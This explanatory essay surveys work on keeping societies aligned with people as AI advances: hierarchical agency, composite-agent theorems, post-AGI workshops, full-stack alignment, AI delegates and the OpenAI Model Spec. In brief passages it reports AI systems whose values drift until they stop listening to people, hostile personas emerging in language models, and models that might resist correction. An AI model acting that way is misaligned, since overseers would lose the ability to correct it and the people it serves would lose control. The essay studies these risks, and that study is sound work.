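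Such a formalism would have to represent wholes and parts as the same type of object, so that one theory covers a person, a department and a corporation. It would also have to be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and superagents that gain agency by taking it from their members. Finally, its objects would need something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit thinks no existing theory does all three. Game theory works well for agents on one level, such as two firms or two countries, but has no comparably good account of how a composite agent relates to its parts. Social choice theory combines individual preferences into a collective decision or contract, but not into another agent that could want something from its members. Markets work in both directions, since traders move prices and prices guide traders, but bids and prices leave out advice, side deals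 and loyalty. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which divide the world into agent and environment, don't include goals.

Kulveit is most hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and when a prediction fails, it can either revise the prediction or change the world to match. Someone who predicts they will be holding a cup of tea makes the prediction true by picking one up. Goals are then a kind of belief, and predictions pass up and down between levels, so a company's wish for loyal staff might be written in the same terms as an employee's wish for tea. To explain why people don't simply revise every failed prediction, the theory adds that evolution fixes some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so the body has to act to make them true. Kulveit compares the state of the mathematics to quantum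 mechanics in the 1920s, and told Filan in 2024 that he would not claim ACS was "there yet".

Several commenters doubted that a formal theory is the right goal. One pointed out that economists have long applied game theory to firms and their employees without finding simple solutions. Another argued that people who study economies or nations use mathematics for parts of a system and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit replied that formal objectives should hold up better as AI becomes more capable. For example, a developer can train a model with an equation that measures surprise, or with a plain instruction to make what it reads less surprising. The instruction depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and heavy training could distort that interpretation.

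A commenter drawing on physics questioned the first requirement, because large systems often follow different rules from their parts. Kulveit only needs states and citizens to be describable in the same mathematical terms, and they can still behave differently. But a citizen, unlike a state, can suffer, so a theory that treats both as the same type of thing would need some other way to record that the citizen matters more.

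### A first set of theorems

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, has since helped to prove formal results about agents made of agents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, giving higher probability to outcomes the agent favours. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned. To form a composite agent they take a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities and rescale it to add up to one. Member *i*, with distribution P*ᵢ*, benefits from joining composite P if this quantity is positive:

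Δ*ᵢ* = Σ P(o) log P*ᵢ*(o) − Σ P*ᵢ*(o) log P*ᵢ*(o)

The first sum is the member's expected utility under the composite, and the second is its expected utility under its own distribution. In a hypothetical example with equal weights, two members strongly favour outcome C but disagree about A and B.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected utility of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
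| Member 2 alone | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Geometric average | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |
| Ordinary average | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |

Both members gain from the geometric average because it strengthens the outcome they agree on enough to offset their compromise over A and B. They both lose from the ordinary average, which amounts to picking one member at random as dictator.

Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make some members better off without making another worse off. The geometric average also fails when there are only two outcomes, because a compromise between two positions always moves at least one member away from its favourite. With three or more outcomes, the geometric average can benefit every member, but some sets of agents are too incompatible for any choice of weights to achieve this.

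These theorems satisfy Kulveit's first requirement, because a combination of distributions is itself a distribution, and arguably satisfy the third. They do much less to satisfy the second. Lee and colleagues apply them to neural networks, for example to explain how strengthening a benevolent persona in a language model can bring out a hostile one. Applying them to a society would mean adding the influence of the whole on its members, because the definition of a composite takes the members' distributions as given. If a cult converted its members so completely that their distributions matched its own, every Δ would be zero, and the cult would count as a success by the paper's weaker criterion, that no member loses by joining.

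Few people work on such questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers on a broad agenda whose contributors include Ngo, Kulveit and several organizations. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit called hierarchical agency a "moonshot" and said that ACS spent most of its time on models of agents with limited reasoning and on experiments with language models, such as having them negotiate. In *ACS is hiring*, Kulveit (2025) advertised for people to study gradual disempowerment, the psychology of language models and the spread of ideologies between AIs.

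### The friendly Leviathan

Douglas describes two tempting simplifications of the problem. Someone who looks only at the whole may conclude that people are the civilization and so cannot lose control of it. Someone who looks only at how the parts influence the whole will want to give individuals more power, for instance by strengthening democracy. Douglas thinks this second view leaves out how much a society shapes what its members want. Healthy democracies have constitutions, elected representatives and law enforcement, and citizens who want them. People can also vote against their own long-term interests or for destructive changes in values.

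Civilization therefore has to be aligned with people, and people to some extent with civilization. Douglas acknowledges that this may sound like totalitarian brainwashing. He wants a "friendly Leviathan" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state) that is neither too strong nor absent. A good theory would explain, for example, why the Constitution of the United States has not led to a centralization of power. It would also have to distinguish teaching children to value fair elections from teaching them to obey a party, which is the same distinction as the earlier one between the family and the cult.

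More direct democracy would not guarantee that a country serves the people in it. Even if every law went to a referendum, the majority in the three-part example could still impose X on part 3, and whoever controlled the media could change how many people supported each side before the vote. Because of doubts like these, Kulveit and colleagues want to clarify what it means for a large system to serve the individuals in it.

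### Whether people should stay in control

Ecosystem alignment assumes that people ought to keep their influence, and some people reject this. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, considers violent disempowerment, in which AIs seize power by force, morally bad, but thinks it is probably good, or at least neutral, for people to hand over power peacefully through legal and economic processes. He expects automation to create so much wealth that people could live well on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives and the few jobs for which customers prefer a human.

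Barnett was responding to Kulveit, who had attacked an essay by Mechanize for treating full automation as inevitable. Kulveit argued that this denies that civilization could become better at acting as an agent. Humanity coordinates badly now, but a civilization that could form and pursue intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless. Another commenter answered that such a civilization might take 100 to 500 years to emerge, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50 years. Kulveit's argument shows at most that automation is not inevitable, and it leaves open whether a voluntary handover would be wrong.

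Barnett's case depends heavily on the handover of power being voluntary. In a divided society, the consent may come from a majority, from the owners of the AIs, or from people whose wishes the AIs have already shaped. A peaceful handover may also end badly. In 2023 Barnett described a scenario in which AIs take over nearly all work and decisions while still serving people, but their values then drift until they stop listening to people, which ends in human disempowerment or extinction. He later said this remained his best guess at how AI could go wrong. People who had already given up their power would have no way to reverse the drift.

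### The search for a stable good outcome

Researchers have held a series of workshops on what a good society could look like once AI exceeds human abilities. The organizers announced the first in *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), where they listed hierarchical agency among the relevant fields and asked which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do what people can do, and an equilibrium is an arrangement that nobody has both the incentive and the power to upset.

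The first workshop took place on 14 July 2025, and its speakers disagreed about whether competition rules out such an arrangement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can pressure states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states compete. This is somewhat reassuring if the United States and China leave everyone else behind, but less so if a third state can catch up. Ngo proposed that very unequal beings could live together as parents and children do. But evolution gave parents strong reasons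 to care for their children, and someone would have to find a substitute for those reasons in AI.

In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud (2025) concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for society to keep respecting human interests. He thought the best available plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that holding a workshop would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation.

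After the second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, one participant reported that nobody had good answers but that people were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Another found little specific discussion of economics and politics after AGI, and thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them. The organizers still asked whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage when they announced a third workshop, for May 2026 in Berkeley (*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, 2026).

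## Aligning AI systems and institutions together: full-stack alignment and AI delegates

Some researchers would rather redesign particular institutions now than wait for a theory of how a whole civilization could stay aligned. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. Its roughly thirty authors include Duvenaud and several people who work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization. The "stack" runs from the individual user through apps and companies to markets and governments. A trading bot, for example, can obey its firm perfectly while exploiting gaps in the market's rules at everyone else's expense.

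### How a wish for connection becomes revenue

The main example is social media. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and opens an app because she wants close friends. The recommendation system cannot measure friendship, so it uses engagement, such as clicks and minutes spent on the app. An hour of scrolling through strangers' arguments counts for more than a two-minute message that arranges a dinner. The company counts her as a daily active user whether or not she makes a friend, advertisers pay to reach her, and investors look at quarterly revenue. A change to the app that leaves her lonelier but keeps her scrolling therefore looks like an improvement by the measures that the recommendation system, the company, advertisers and investors use.

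Edelman and colleagues give three causes for failures of this kind. The first is that incentives at one level distort values at another, as they do here. The second is that collective goals go unexpressed. For example, political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, so parents and voters argue about scores and nobody puts forward the goal of raising creative, well-rounded citizens. The third is slow renegotiation, in which regulators and voters take years to correct a system that changes much faster.

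Researchers have begun to test other ways of ranking posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the first direct comparisons of several alternative algorithms on several platforms. The goal was to reduce polarization without reducing engagement. Engagement matters because a company that depends on advertising is unlikely to adopt a ranking that reduces the time users spend on its platform.

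### Three ways to record a value

The woman's wish can stay intact as it moves up the stack only if somebody writes it down in a form that both machines and institutions can use. Edelman and colleagues compare three forms, and a hard case shows how they differ. A Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion, and the developer asks the public how the chatbot should respond.

| Form | From an opponent of abortion | From a supporter of abortion rights |
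|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Ranks advice to keep the baby above advice to end the pregnancy | Ranks them the other way round |
| Plain text | "Pro-life" | "Pro-choice" |
| Thick model of value | Help her find people with more life experience who can offer perspective | Help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda |

A preference ranking records what people choose but not why, so choices driven by addiction, social pressure and careful judgment all look the same. Plain text can hold more, but a slogan may express little besides loyalty to a political side, and how it applies to a particular conversation is unclear. A thick model of value is a structured representation that records what a value is for and how it differs from a passing preference. In the version in the table, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them, and not merely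 as a means to something else. For example, when you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, looking for one quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a practical matter.

Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a thick model:

- It should separate values from fads, addictions and the effects of manipulation.
- It should represent shared norms and public goods, such as trust within a community, as well as individual wants.
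- It should record enough of the reasons behind a value for people or machines to apply it in new situations.

The thick entries in the table are compatible, since a chatbot could do both. But this is partly because they address the easier question of how to advise one person. A legislature could not use either to decide whether abortion should be legal.

### A trial with 500 Americans

The thick entries come from a trial in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). Its 500 participants matched the American population by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions, about abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider when answering that question. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4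 asked what good thing it protected, or about a time when they had lived by it. In the end, 97% of participants produced a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge tact wiser than bluntness, and respect wiser than tact, then tact gains some of the support for bluntness and passes part of it on to respect.

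The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts.

This is a good result for such divisive questions, but the method may have produced some of the agreement. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the outcome. They also left training a model on such a graph for later work. More seriously, they consider the method poorly suited to power struggles in which one side must lose, and a company and the workers it no longer needs may be in that position.

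### Five applications

Edelman and colleagues want to use thick models in three kinds of AI agent and two kinds of institution. A "value-stewardship" agent would help people work out what they care about. If a user asked it for a healthy-living plan, it would check whether they wanted vitality and joy or just better blood test results. A "normatively competent" agent would pick up unwritten rules, so that an AI moderator would not ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Tan Zhi-Xuan has helped develop a model of this, in which an agent infers what others want and then looks for shared behaviour that those wants cannot explain. For example, if drivers in a hurry all stop at an empty crossing, the agent can infer that there is probably a rule. The third kind, negotiating agents, would tell one another which values they are committed to and look for deals that each side could justify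 to the other.

On the institutional side, AI systems representing citizens would hold a structured record of their values and negotiate with companies as fast as the companies' own AI systems act. Edelman and colleagues imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before those people can respond democratically.

The remaining application, an economy that rewards what people find meaningful, has come closest to being tested. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* describes an AI-run body that pools many customers, asks what they hope to get from a product, and pays the supplier according to how much of it they get. For example, instead of 10,000 people each paying a flat $20 a month for an AI tutor, their intermediary might pay $12 each if they learned little and $30 if they learned a lot. Airlines already buy some aircraft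 maintenance in a similar way, paying for planes that can fly on schedule. Learning and friendship are much harder to measure, and the institute is betting that AI can measure them cheaply.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to try this with 200 people in the summer of 2025. An AI would ask them about their social lives, match them with outings and events, and pay the organizers. The researchers would then compare how satisfied people were with how satisfied they would have been with what they arranged themselves. In August 2025 the institute was still recruiting early users in *Looking for testers for a Social App*, and its list of posts from April 2026 includes no results.

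Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. *Aligning to context*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey, estimates that the wider research area has about five full-time researchers.

### Delegates that bargain

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts in public life on behalf of one person or group. The case for delegates rests on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people who harm one another could agree on payments that leave both sides better off, without a regulator. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal usually costs more than the deal is worth.

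Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI delegates could remove most of this cost. One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck that could cut through a residential street. Suppose the shortcut saves $6, and twenty households would each want 50 cents to put up with the fumes. They would want $10 in total, so the truck should go round. If only eight households minded, the truck could pay them $4 and still save $2. Negotiating with twenty households over $6 isn't worth the effort, so today a council either bans trucks or lets them all through. Delegates could negotiate each case instantly, and could let a neighbour in labour through for free. They could also form coalitions, so that 10,000 residents could name a single price to a factory that wants to pollute more.

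This idea has some institutional support. In a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes a future in which faithful AI agents cheaply mobilize people, negotiate for them and verify agreements.

Easier bargaining would help most with competition. Firms that would prefer to keep human staff, but fear being the only ones to do so, could agree to keep them and check that the others complied. Douglas thinks that perfect, frictionless trade would greatly weaken many of the dangers from AI, but not all. Technology can also make people self-destructive without any competition, as some drugs do. A faithful delegate would then keep bargaining for whatever its owner had come to want.

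Friction can also be useful. A commenter on Krier's essay pointed out that effort can signal real interest, and that employers now struggle with floods of job applications that AI tailors with no effort from the applicant. Easier communication also does not make people honest about their price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade. Krier suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but require someone to impose the tax.

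Experiments with AI negotiators suggest that the quality of a delegate would matter a lot. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested sales between buyer and seller agents, people with weaker agents lost significant sums to stronger agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realized more of the possible gains from a supply contract and more reliably avoided deals that were worse than no deal. A better record of values may not help much by itself. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early but did not reliably get better results, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

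Better models may fix this, and Krier proposes using public funding to give everybody a good one. But a better model cannot make up for a weak bargaining position. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly seller whichever model they used.

### Bargaining with nothing to offer

In the truck example, the households get paid only if they have a right to clean air. If the truck has a right to pass, they must pay at least $6 to keep it away. They value clean air at $10, so this would be worth it to them, but households with no money cannot pay and have to breathe the fumes. People who own little and whose labour nobody needs are in this position in almost every negotiation, and even a coalition of 10,000 of them has only its rights to sell.

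Krier recognizes the problem. The essay takes existing law as the starting point for who holds which rights, leaves changes to democratic politics, and would settle some community questions by equal votes rather than by willingness to pay. These are sensible protections, but they come from the state rather than from bargaining. Krier also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot make binding promises because nobody stands above them to enforce those promises. Krier proposes using public records and automated audits to make abuse more visible and therefore riskier for rulers, which works only while citizens can still punish them.

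### Why institutions would keep using the record

Full-stack alignment has the same weakness. An institution that no longer needs people may have no reason to keep using a faithful record of their values. Edelman offers a partial answer in the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, where he argues that many races to the bottom happen because markets measure poorly what people want. Sugary cereal sells because the market registers the purchase but not the later regret. This argument holds wherever a company would earn more by serving people well if it could measure what they wanted. But a social media company may know that its users are lonely and still earn its money from advertisers.

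Market intermediaries are meant to change who pays for what, to give suppliers a reason to care about the record. But they depend on customers having their own money. The Meaning Alignment Institute warns against leaving people dependent on stipends from whoever controls the wealth that AI creates, but an intermediary that spends those stipends would depend on them too. An intermediary could also become very powerful. Edelman says the group thinks about this danger most, and suggests auditable nonprofits.

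The best available answer is to bind institutions to a record of how they treat people while they still need people, and then to build AI workers that care about what the record shows. Laws and contracts could make a permit or payment invalid unless an independent audit shows that it served the people affected. Such rules can outlast the bargaining power that produced them, but a state that no longer needs its citizens could repeal them. It would still need AI labour, as would any institution that had stopped needing human labour, so AI systems that refused to help cheat people could partly replace the implicit alignment that came from needing people. Klingefjord and colleagues argue along these lines that models aligned only with their operators will do what they are told, including waging wars and making addictive products.

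An operator could replace a model that resists bad orders with a more obedient one. Such a model may also resist correction when its own values are wrong, and whoever trains it would decide what those values are.

AI companies already publish documents that state such values. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent. Developers direct the models within limits OpenAI sets, and users direct them within the developers' limits.

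The Model Spec guides one company's models, not the institutions that use them. A bank could run its lending on a model that explains every loan clearly and leaves each customer free to decide. The bank could also dismiss its loan officers, close its branches and stop lending in towns where few people have an income, all without the model violating the Model Spec.
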